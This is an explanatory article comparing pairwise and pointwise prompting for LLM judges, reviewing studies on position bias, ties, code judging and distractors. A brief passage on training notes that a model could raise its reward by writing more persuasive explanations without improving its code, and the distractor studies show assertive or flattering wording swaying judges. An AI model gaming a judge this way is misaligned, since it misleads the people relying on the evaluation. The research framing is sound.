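# Pairwise or pointwise prompting for LLM judges, and whether judges should see the full response

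## How a language model is asked to judge, and what it is shown

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that evaluates what other models have written. A researcher gives it a question and one or more answers and asks it to evaluate them, and it returns a score or a preference. Researchers disagree about whether the judge should compare two answers side by side or score each one alone, and about whether it should read everything the answering model wrote or only the part that has to be right, such as the final code.

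People use LLM judges when other ways of checking are slow, expensive or unavailable. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but most requests to a chatbot have no single correct reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which made "LLM-as-a-judge" a standard term, reports that older metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, do not work for such questions either. Code is easier to check because it can be run against tests, but somebody has to write the tests and manage the machines that run them. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives that burden as a reason for judging code without running it.

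Human graders can assess almost anything, but they are expensive. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had three researchers compare pairs of chatbot answers to 80 questions. Each pair took about three minutes, and the estimated cost was $30 per grader. One pass over the same questions with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, cost $2. Human verdicts can also be wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a crowdworker who is short of time may simply favour the longer or more plausible answer when judging a hard proof or a long program.

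### Three prompt formats

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. Model A replies that its function "goes through the list once and keeps the largest value found", and gives this code:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0  # smallest possible value
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Model B's reply differs only in one line, which starts `best` at the first number in the list and has no comment. B's function works for any non-empty list, but A's wrongly returns 0 when all the numbers are negative.

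In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it. One prompt contains the user's request and A's reply, which the judge might score 6 out of 10. A separate prompt contains the same request and B's reply, which the judge might score 9. A program then compares the two scores and declares B the winner.

In pairwise comparison, one prompt contains the request and both replies, and the judge picks the better one. Here the output would be "B", which doesn't indicate how good either reply is.

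A third format puts both answers in one prompt but asks for a score for each, so the output might be "6 9". Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call this pairwise scoring and use "pairwise ranking" for a plain choice between two answers. Pairwise scoring produces numbers, as pointwise scoring does, but the judge reads both answers before scoring either.

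*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) formally defines a judgment by its inputs and result. The inputs are a question *q*, two candidate responses *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, a prompt template *p* and settings *θ*, which cover the choice of judge model, the order of the answers and the randomness of the model's output. The result is A, B or tie in pairwise mode, and a number from 1 to 10 in pointwise mode. The definition is useful mainly as a reminder of how much must stay fixed before anyone can attribute a difference in results to the format alone.

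Much of the wording in today's judge prompts comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to test chatbots. Their pairwise prompt tells the judge to be impartial and to consider the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of the two answers. It also tells the judge to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short comparison, then answers A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt for single answers lists the same six qualities and asks for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10.

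For mathematics and reasoning, Zheng and colleagues added two variants. In one, the judge solves the problem itself before looking for mistakes in the answers. In the other, the prompt supplies a reference answer to check against. Two years later, *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), a study of questions on which people disagree, still treated the pointwise and pairwise prompts from MT-Bench as the two standard set-ups.

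Small differences in such prompts can matter. An early prompt for the Vicuna chatbot, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, used the third format and asked for the two scores on the first line, with the explanation below. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the scores cannot have influenced them. Wang and colleagues therefore asked for the explanation first. If a study changes both the format and the position of the explanation, either change could account for a difference in the results.

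### How researchers test a judge

Researchers test a judge on pairs of answers in which the better one is already known. For MT-Bench, people decided which was better: 58 graders, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes, and researchers measured how often the judge agreed with them. For tasks with a right answer, researchers can use correctness instead. Tan and colleagues had one strong model answer difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, several times each. They kept the questions on which it produced at least one correct and one incorrect answer, which gave them 350 pairs. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, they are similar in style, and the judge cannot choose correctly just by recognising the style of a better model.

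The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better answer. A judge that guesses at random will score 50%. If both the judge and the human graders can also choose a tie, chance agreement falls to about 33%.

A tie means the judge expresses no preference. Pairwise judges usually declare a tie only when the prompt offers that option. Radharapu and colleagues offered it throughout, after early trials in which GPT-4o seldom stayed neutral without it. A pointwise judge doesn't need the option, because two answers tie whenever they receive the same whole-number score.

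Those numbers leave out some information. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. These probabilities form the score distribution. Suppose that for answer A the judge assigns 20% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, and for answer B it assigns 60% to 7 and 40% to 8. The likeliest score is 7 for both, so they tie. The average score is 7.1 for A and 7.4 for B, so B wins. Wang and colleagues call these two methods the mode and the mean. Calculating the mean requires access to the probabilities as well as the judge's text.

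The way a study counts ties can greatly change its reported accuracy. Suppose a pointwise judge ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, ranks 10 incorrectly, and gives both responses the same score in the other 30. If ties count as failures, its accuracy is 60%. Wang and colleagues give half a point for each tie, which is what random guessing would earn on average, and this raises the judge's accuracy to 75%.

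Pairwise judging has a complication of its own. An order effect, or position bias, is a change in the verdict caused only by which answer comes first. The standard precaution is balanced orders: the judge sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the researcher combines the two verdicts. Wang and colleagues define a conflict rate from the same procedure, the fraction of pairs on which the two verdicts differ:

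conflict rate = (number of pairs whose verdict changes after the swap) / (number of pairs)

Some such changes come from randomness in the judge's output rather than from order, since most judges can change their verdict on an identical prompt. Yagubyan measures this randomness separately by repeating the same comparison many times and calculating the flip rate, which is the share of repetitions that differ from the most common verdict.

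Studies also use different rules to combine the verdicts from the two orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. Tan and colleagues count a preference in one order and a tie in the other as a preference, but mark contradictions and ties in both orders as wrong. When the judge gives scores, another option is to average each answer's scores over the two positions, as Wang and colleagues do.

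The scoring rule changes what counts as a bad result. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one of the two orders for every pair, so its average accuracy over both orders is 50%, the same as guessing. Under the stricter rule in *JudgeBench*, it scores zero. A judge that guesses at random and never declares a tie is right in both orders for a quarter of the pairs, so chance under that rule is 25%. An accuracy of 45% could therefore be worse than guessing in a study that averages over both orders and well above it in one that uses the stricter rule.

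### The layers of a response

The second choice is how much of an answer to show the judge. A chatbot's reply to a programming request usually includes prose around the code, and the code has comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. A program can remove the prose and comments before the reply is passed to the judge.

| What the judge reads | In the example of model A |
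|---|---|
| Raw response | The sentence about going through the list once, and the code with its comment |
| Code with comments | The function, including the note "smallest possible value" |
| Code without comments | The function alone |

Jiang and colleagues compared these three versions. In mathematics or factual questions, the equivalent of bare code is the final answer, a number or a name, without the steps that led to it.

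A's comment shows why the choice is not obvious. "Smallest possible value" is false, since numbers can be negative. The comment helps a careful judge find the error because it reveals the assumption behind the zero, but a careless judge might accept it as fact and pass the code. Other parts of a reply, such as a confident tone, may have no bearing on correctness. A confident tone is a distractor, meaning a feature that can affect the verdict without being part of the quality being judged.

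Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. The trace is often much longer than the answer and often hidden from users. A judge shown the trace sees more than the raw response, which contains only what the model wrote for the user. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) represents a model's output for a question *q* as a pair (*r*, *a*), where *r* is the trace and *a* the answer. The same judge decides twice whether the answer is correct, once from *q* and *a*, and once from *q*, *a* and *r*. Any systematic difference between the two sets of verdicts comes from access to the trace.

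The judge may also write reasoning, which is easy to confuse with the reasoning in the response because the literature calls both "chain of thought". The dispute over the full response is about the reasoning the judge reads. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning the judge writes. It ran the same small models as judges with and without written reasoning before the verdict, and kept the answers and the content of the prompt the same. Removing A's explanation or comment would instead change what the judge reads. A judge can read bare code and write a page of analysis before it decides, or read a full reply and answer with a single letter.

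### Where the choices matter

Some tasks determine which format to use. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how judges grade mathematical solutions written by people, links pairwise judging to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring to tasks that need an absolute score, such as grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students. A student who hands in one solution wants to know how good it is, and there may be no second solution to compare it with.

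Elsewhere both formats are possible, but they need different numbers of judgments. A benchmark that ranks six models needs six pointwise scores per question. Comparing every pair takes 15 judgments, or 30 if each pair is judged in both orders, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of models. The ranking also depends on correct verdicts, since a judge that favours longer explanations will rank models that write them higher, whether or not their answers are better.

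The same arithmetic applies when a system samples several answers to one question and keeps the best. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested judges on sets of ten answers. Comparing every pair takes 45 judgments, before any are repeated with the order swapped, while rating each answer separately takes ten. But on a scale from 1 to 5, several answers can tie for the top rating, which leaves no single best answer. Zhou and colleagues keep all the tied answers and report the worst, best and average results. If three answers tie and two of them are correct, the result for that question is 0 at worst, 1 at best and two thirds on average.

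In training, the judge's output becomes the reward, the number that a model learns to increase. A pointwise judge scores each sampled answer separately. In the pairwise method described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. Training this way took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a similar scheme but judges each pair in both orders, so each answer in a group of *n* takes part in 2(*n* − 1) comparisons. A group of eight therefore requires 56 calls to the judge, compared with eight for pointwise scoring.

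Training also makes the second choice matter more. A model in training can change any text that affects its reward, including its explanations and comments. If the judge reads them, the model may earn a higher reward by explaining its code more persuasively without changing the code. Showing the judge only the code prevents this, but the judge then misses anything useful in the explanation.

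## The case for comparing two answers side by side

Supporters of pairwise comparison argue that scores are hard to assign consistently. To give an answer 7 out of 10, a judge needs a stable sense of what a 7 is, and it has to apply the same standard in a separate prompt when it scores the other answer. In a comparison, the judge can see that B is better than A without knowing whether B deserves a 7 or a 9. Supporters add that a small difference, such as the starting value in the `largest` function, is easier to notice when the judge sees both versions together.

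Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, make this argument about models that check their own work. Their method has a model write several solutions to a problem and then pick the best one itself. They argue that a model scoring each solution alone has nothing to measure it against, so it often gives high scores to solutions that look plausible but are wrong. They also appeal to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into ratings. It gives each answer a hidden quality *s*, and the chance that a judge prefers B to A depends only on the difference between the two:

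P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

If B's quality is one unit higher than A's, B wins about 73% of the time. Adding five units to both doesn't change that rate, so comparisons alone can't reveal an absolute level of quality. This is a weak reason to distrust absolute scores, though Singh and colleagues treat it as one. The formula limits what we can learn from comparisons, and a pointwise judge doesn't get its scores from comparisons. A teacher with a good answer key can give marks that mean the same thing for every student. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models can do this too.

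### From psychology to language models

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment", which derives a scale from people's choices between pairs of things. Researchers in education have used comparative judgment to assess essays. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) cites Thurstone and the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt for evidence that people are more consistent, and agree more with each other, when they compare things than when they grade them. It adds that a person can usually check a comparison easily, but can't easily say whether a particular 7 should have been an 8.

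The researchers were studying how to choose texts for training language models, and they ran a small test before settling on a format. They ranked ten documents by writing style, using their collective judgment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, then rated each document from 1 to 10 and, separately, compared all 45 possible pairs. They measured agreement with their ranking by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.79 for comparisons and 0.61 for individual ratings. If there were no ties, comparisons ordered about 40 of the 45 pairs as the researchers had, and individual ratings about 36.

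The test is weak evidence because it used only ten documents and asked about a matter of taste, and its judge is long obsolete. It is interesting mainly for the work that followed. Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge 250,000 pairs of texts for each of four qualities, in both orders. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a small model that rates any single text. Like Thurstone, they used comparisons to build a scale.

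Search was another early use of pairwise prompting. Qin and colleagues (2024) asked a model which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and gained more than 10% on average over pointwise prompts, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). The 2026 paper also describes how to reduce the number of comparisons by comparing only some of the pairs and using the Bradley–Terry model to estimate all the ratings together.

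### CodeJudgeBench

Unlike writing style, code can be tested for correctness. Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench from 1,055 programming-contest problems, dated May 2023 to April 2025, in LiveCodeBench, which collects them from sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder. Three strong models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote several responses to each task, and four others wrote more programs for the code-generation task.

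For code generation, Jiang and colleagues counted a response as good if it passed every unit test that came with the problem, and bad if it failed any. (A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output.) They then drew one good and one bad response at random to make a pair. They dropped problems on which a model's responses were all good or all bad.

Code repair works the same way, except that the judge also sees a faulty program and its error message and chooses between two attempted fixes. In the test-writing task, each response is a unit test, and the judge must pick the one whose expected output is correct. The two tests in a pair use different inputs, so the judge can't find the mistake by looking for where they differ.

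The judges were 26 models, some built for judging. General-purpose models received the pairwise prompt from *JudgeBench*, which tells the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the responses. The judge had to pick a winner. Jiang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| Task | Pairs | Best judge | Median judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 2,103 | 82% | 66% |
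| Code repair | 2,409 | 85% | 69% |
| Test writing | 840 | 79% | 62% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge on all three tasks, averaging 82.1%. Claude 4 Sonnet followed at 79.9%, and QwQ-32B was the best open-weight model at 76.4%. Scores divided most clearly by whether a model writes a long reasoning trace. The 17 models that do each averaged above 62%, and the other nine each fell below 60%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 65.6%, while Self-Taught-70B, a much larger model trained specifically to judge, scored 56.4%.

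Test writing was the hardest task for most judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because models see less of it in training and have less context to work with. The tests' different inputs may also matter. If a judge has to work out each expected output separately, seeing both tests helps it little.

These results measure how well models compare two responses, but they don't show that comparing is better than scoring. Two of the 26 judges, both versions of AceCodeRM, scored each response alone and averaged only 53% and 55%. But neither is a reasoning model, and the other judges without reasoning traces did little better when given both responses.

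### When scores tie

To compare the two formats, Jiang and colleagues had ten reasoning models score each code-generation response on its own, from 1 to 5. The table compares these results with the same models' pairwise accuracy on the same 1,011 pairs, as reported in the first version of the preprint. A later version enlarged the code-generation set to 2,103 pairs but kept the original pointwise figures.

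| Judge | Pointwise: right | Wrong | Tie | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 7% | 47% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46% | 8% | 47% | 75% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 42% | 12% | 46% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 11% | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 10% | 52% | 71% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 38% | 17% | 45% | 71% |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 33% | 31% | 37% | 72% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27% | 17% | 56% | 66% |
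| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24% | 16% | 60% | 65% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 31% | 47% | 67% |

On average, the judges gave the correct program a higher score in 35% of pairs when they scored programs separately, and picked it in 71% when they compared the two side by side. Nearly half of the pointwise results were ties, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how you count them. But ties don't explain the whole gap. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave two programs different scores, it scored the wrong one higher more often than the correct one, yet it chose correctly in two thirds of comparisons.

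Jiang and colleagues attribute the ties partly to judges seeing one program at a time, which makes it hard to tell two very similar programs apart and leads judges to give them the same score. They also argue that a graded scale is a poor fit for code because code is either correct or incorrect.

That second argument is a fair objection to a five-point scale, but it isn't a reason to use pairwise comparison. If a program is either right or wrong, the obvious prompt shows the judge one program and asks whether it is correct. If only correctness counts, "Which is better?" has no true answer when both programs work or both fail. In CodeJudgeBench, though, every pair has exactly one correct response, so a pairwise judge that finds a bug in A can pick B without checking it, a shortcut that a pointwise judge doesn't have.

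A yes/no prompt would produce ties as well. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of correct programs and 80% of incorrect ones, and its mistakes are independent. It will accept only the correct program in 64% of pairs and only the incorrect one in 4%. In the remaining 32% it gives both programs the same verdict. Those ties don't help someone who must pick one program, but for someone deciding whether to use either, a verdict that both are wrong may be the most valuable thing a judge can report, and a forced comparison can't express it. CodeJudgeBench tested pointwise judging only on the scale from 1 to 5, so it doesn't show whether comparison would beat a yes/no verdict.

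Jiang and colleagues also changed their stated reason for preferring pairwise judging between versions of the preprint. In the first, they concluded that it suits coding because coding tasks have clear right and wrong answers. In the later version, they conclude that such tasks need "more fine-grained analysis of candidate responses", although the argument about right and wrong answers remains in the body of the paper. The newer wording fits the evidence better, since seeing a second program could plausibly help a judge read similar programs closely.

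The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 with a new abstract. The preprint's abstract listed the advantage of pairwise comparison among the main findings. Jiang and colleagues now leave it out and emphasise how easily judges change their verdicts when someone reorders the responses, renames variables or adds misleading comments. The change suggests that they no longer regard the prompting advice as the main lesson, although omitting a result from an abstract doesn't withdraw it.

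There is more direct evidence outside CodeJudgeBench that scores can hide differences a judge can detect. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used both formats on the same 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 of them, the two pointwise scores were equal although the study's reference measure favoured one response. When asked to compare those responses, the judge chose one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 66% where the difference in quality was small to 94% where it was large, so equal scores didn't always mean that the responses were close in quality.

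### Choosing among more than two answers

People who use a judge to select code usually have more than two candidates. Jiang and colleagues therefore sampled five responses per problem and paired each correct response with all the incorrect ones. The judge passes only if it prefers the correct response every time. This rule is demanding, since a judge that chooses correctly in 80% of single comparisons, with independent errors, would prefer the correct response to all four incorrect ones only 41% of the time.

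As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the test in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42% when it had written them itself. No judge exceeded 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs. AceReason-Nemotron-14B matched Qwen3-14B on single pairs but did worse on this test, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a strong order effect. The test had no pointwise arm, but it shows that a judge with respectable accuracy on single pairs can select poorly when several comparisons all have to be right.

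*V1* does include a pointwise arm. Singh and colleagues had models choose among their own solutions to coding and mathematics problems, typically 16 at a time. Both formats used a scale from 1 to 10, but in one the model scored a single solution per prompt and in the other it scored two together. Scoring in pairs raised the accuracy of the chosen solution by up to 10 percentage points. Because the scale was the same in both, the gain can't come from doing without a scale. It supports the other half of the argument, that a judge does better with both answers in view. (The pairwise method also chose its opponents adaptively, matching solutions with similar ratings, so it differed from the baseline in more than the prompt.)

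A later experiment makes the result for code less clear. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two models choose among 128 of their own solutions. The paper compares pointwise scoring, the pairwise method from *V1*, and its own method, which scores random groups of four solutions together. On mathematics and puzzles, groups of four beat the better of the other two methods by 2 to 7 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached about the same peak accuracy.

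The difference may come from how each study used its extra computation. Singh and colleagues matched the computation used in pairwise judging by giving the pointwise judge more solutions to score. Buvanesh and colleagues had theirs score the same solutions repeatedly and averaged the results, which reduces random errors and breaks many ties. In code, at least, scoring each solution several times seems to give a pointwise judge some of the advantage of comparison.

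Averaging has a limit, which Buvanesh and colleagues describe with a simple identity. Let *p* be the probability that an incorrect solution scores at least as high as a correct one. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If *p* is 0.3, they are 0.09 and 0.21. Repeated scoring reduces the variance by making the ordering of a pair more consistent, but some pairs end up consistently in the wrong order. Pointwise scoring had more of this bias than scoring in groups, on both code and mathematics. Lower bias on code didn't produce a higher peak accuracy, probably because a better ordering of all 128 solutions doesn't always change which one comes first.

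### Whether another judge would agree

In a benchmark, a judge scores many systems on many questions, and their average scores determine the ranking. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied how much such rankings depend on the choice of judge. The main experiment used 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt set-ups each. The systems answered questions from MT-Bench and three other sets, and nine judges each scored the answers three times, from 0 to 5, under a generic rubric.

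Anand then divided the variation in the scores by source. Some of it, V<sub>s</sub>, reflects real differences between systems. Some arises because a system does unusually well on particular questions (V<sub>sq</sub>), and some because a particular judge is unusually generous to a particular system (V<sub>sj</sub>). There is also a part specific to each combination of system, question and judge (V<sub>sqj</sub>), and random variation between repeated runs (V<sub>e</sub>). With *n*<sub>q</sub> questions, *n*<sub>j</sub> judges and *n*<sub>r</sub> runs, reliability is the share of variation in the final averages that comes from the systems themselves:

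reliability = V<sub>s</sub> / (V<sub>s</sub> + V<sub>sq</sub>/n<sub>q</sub> + V<sub>sj</sub>/n<sub>j</sub> + V<sub>sqj</sub>/(n<sub>q</sub>n<sub>j</sub>) + V<sub>e</sub>/(n<sub>q</sub>n<sub>j</sub>n<sub>r</sub>))

More questions shrink every source of error except V<sub>sj</sub>. A judge with a taste for one system's style will overrate that system on the thousandth question as it did on the first. With a single judge, then, reliability can never exceed

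ceiling = V<sub>s</sub> / (V<sub>s</sub> + V<sub>sj</sub>)

For MT-Bench questions under the generic rubric, the ceiling on a single judge's reliability was 0.600, which means that judges' favouritism varied two thirds as much as real quality did. A common threshold for acceptable reliability is 0.8. A single judge could not reach it with any number of questions, and with 30 questions it would take 25 judges. However, the panel included one deliberately weak judge and one outdated one. With only the six current models, the ceiling on MT-Bench rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five. On the other three question sets, the ceiling was between 0.829 and 0.929, so one good judge could be enough.

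A better pointwise prompt also helped a great deal. Anand replaced the generic rubric with MT-Bench's own template, including its 10-point scale and reference answers. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched systems, questions and judges. The number of judges needed with 30 questions fell from 18 to three. Because the template, scale and reference answers changed together, the experiment can't show which one caused the improvement. It does show that a poor result for pointwise scoring may be due to the particular rubric used.

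The pairwise experiment was much smaller. Four judges compared each of 12 systems with the same baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986 (uncertainty range 0.934 to 1), and disagreement between judges about particular systems almost disappeared. The systems were easy to tell apart because they ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models, but the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the 2023 models.

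Anand argues that even the low ends of the uncertainty ranges, 0.934 for all the systems and 0.824 for the newer ones, are above every pointwise ceiling in the study. This is true for the nine-judge panel and the MT-Bench template, whose ceilings go no higher than 0.798, but the six current judges had pointwise ceilings as high as 0.929, which is above the 0.824 for newer systems. The pairwise and pointwise tests also used different systems, questions and judges. Comparison probably makes judges agree more, but the advantage over a well-designed pointwise test with strong judges could be modest.

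Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Anand checked this on SummEval, a set of summaries that human experts had rated. Going from one judge and ten texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised the reliability of pointwise scores from 0.711 to 0.959, but their rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Judges who share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, will agree with one another in either format. On the public benchmarks, answer length accounted for 13% to 17% of the differences between systems.

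## The case for scoring each answer alone

Either format can reward a longer answer for its length, but supporters of pointwise scoring argue that comparison makes such preferences worse. Suppose two programs for the `largest` function are both correct, and one comes with a confident introduction. A judge that must say which is better has to find a difference, and the introduction may be the only one, whereas a judge that scores each program for correctness can give both full marks. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) also argue that superficial features influence a pointwise judge less because it sees each output "in isolation".

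A developer can also set a minimum score and reject both programs, which a forced comparison doesn't allow.

These arguments assume that a judge sticks to the stated criterion when it scores an answer alone, but a confident tone could raise that score too.

### Distracted evaluation

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this by adding distractors to answers and watching how each format responded. They call the effect distracted evaluation. Let *x* be the request, *y* an answer and *p* the criterion the judge is told to apply. Let *y*<sub>f</sub> be the same answer rewritten to add a distractor *f*, with its quality under *p* unchanged. The judge's evaluation *R* is distracted if

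R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y<sub>f</sub> | x, p), although p(y) = p(y<sub>f</sub>)

Whether a feature is a distractor depends on the criterion. Politeness is irrelevant when a judge checks whether an answer uses bullet points, but it may matter when the judge rates a reply to a customer.

The study used three distractors: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (long-winded, elaborate wording) and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement). The judges were four open-weight models from 2024, one small and one large from each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. In comparisons, each judge saw every pair in both orders and could choose a tie, and the researchers combined its probabilities for the three outcomes. For pointwise scoring, they used a 1-to-7 scale and took the mean of the score distribution.

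One dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 requests adapted from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Each request contains a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, and the judge is prompted to consider only the formatting. The other dataset is the part of MT-Bench with human votes, which contains answers from six models from 2023.

On IFEval-TweakSet, the judges first compared pairs in which both answers followed all three rules and one also had a distractor, so the correct result was a tie. MT-Bench has no automatic check, so the researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, rewrote the other one to add a distractor, and asked again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

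| Judge | Equal answers: scores tie | Equal answers: comparisons tie | MT-Bench: scores flip | MT-Bench: comparisons flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of scores. The three distractors had almost the same effect. Larger judges were not reliably more stable. In comparisons, the large Llama model flipped more often than the small one, but the large Qwen model flipped less often than the small one.

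### How much the flips and ties show

A flip is a change of verdict, not necessarily a mistake. Tripathi and colleagues point out that the MT-Bench experiment measures departures from the judge's own baseline, not accuracy. The first verdict may have been wrong. The rewritten answer may also have been better, because a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rewrote answers from weak ones such as LLaMA-13B. It was instructed to leave the facts alone, but it could still have made the answers clearer. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite by the same model, which would have shown how many flips come from rewriting alone.

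A format that often produces ties also gives the judge fewer chances to flip. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores of 6 and 5. If a confident tone raises the 5 to a 6, the tone has distracted the judge, but the result is a tie and doesn't count as a flip, which would take a rise of two points. If the two scores start out equal, there is no losing answer to rewrite, so the pair can't flip. If half of 100 pairs began as ties, nine flips would be 9% of all pairs but 18% of the pairs that could flip. The study reports ties only for IFEval-TweakSet, so readers can't correct the MT-Bench flip rate in this way.

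The ties are hard to explain because the paper defines a tie as two identical scores but says the scores were means of score distributions. Two means, such as 5.83 and 5.86, will rarely be exactly equal. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) makes this point about its own probability-weighted scores. Ties in 85% to 93% of pairs therefore suggest that the researchers rounded the means or used the most likely whole number, but the paper doesn't mention doing either. This matters because rounding could hide a distractor's effect as well as a real difference. If a confident tone added 0.3 to every score, about 70% of the rounded scores would stay the same.

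The answers also weren't always equal. In one of the paper's examples, a formatting rule forbids the words "yes" and "no". The original answer obeys it, but the assertive version breaks it by describing the Arctic as "no place for the faint of heart". A careful judge should prefer the original, so a tie would be an error. One example doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a reason not to treat every tie as correct.

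### Worse answers in a confident tone

Another test in the same study avoids most of these problems because one answer is clearly better. The researchers paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. They then made the worse answer more assertive and repeated the test with the two large judges.

Without the added assertiveness, both formats generally identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke more rules. Adding assertiveness sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when the worse answer broke one or two rules, but hardly changed pointwise accuracy.

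This is better evidence for pointwise scoring than the flip rates. If the scores had stayed the same despite distractors only because they were too coarse to change, they would also have failed to separate good answers from bad ones. But the test used only one distractor, and its task suits pointwise scoring, since a judge can check three simple rules in one answer without seeing another. Finding a bug in a contest program is harder, and Jiang and colleagues found that judges picked the correct program twice as often when they compared two programs as when they scored each one alone.

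Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a weak model could climb a leaderboard by sounding more confident. They ranked the six MT-Bench models twice using Elo, a chess rating system based on wins and losses. One ranking used comparisons and the other used scores, counting the higher score as a win. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive.

The three lowest models in the pairwise ranking, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, all rose considerably. The pointwise ranking moved less, so it may be hard to manipulate. However, it is probably wrong, because its three lowest models were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model when MT-Bench appeared.

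### Winners where scores barely differ

Even without added distractors, a judge may pick a winner between two answers that it scores almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judge answers to 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

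The judges still usually chose a winner, but not always the same one. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common verdict. The figure was above 20% for 28% of questions and reached 56% for one. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can turn weak or nonexistent preferences into unstable verdicts.

The data support a more modest conclusion. The judges could declare a tie, so they didn't have to pick a winner. The order of the answers also varied randomly between trials, so the flips include order effects as well as randomness. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes their output less random, reduced the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%.

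The scores were also noisy. About 45% of their variation came from differences between repeated scores for the same answer, which had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The difference between two single scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.6 × √2 = 0.85 points. If two answers differ by 0.36 points on average, scoring each once will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, assuming roughly normal noise and no rounding. Pointwise scoring doesn't protect against unstable winners unless the judge scores each answer more than once.

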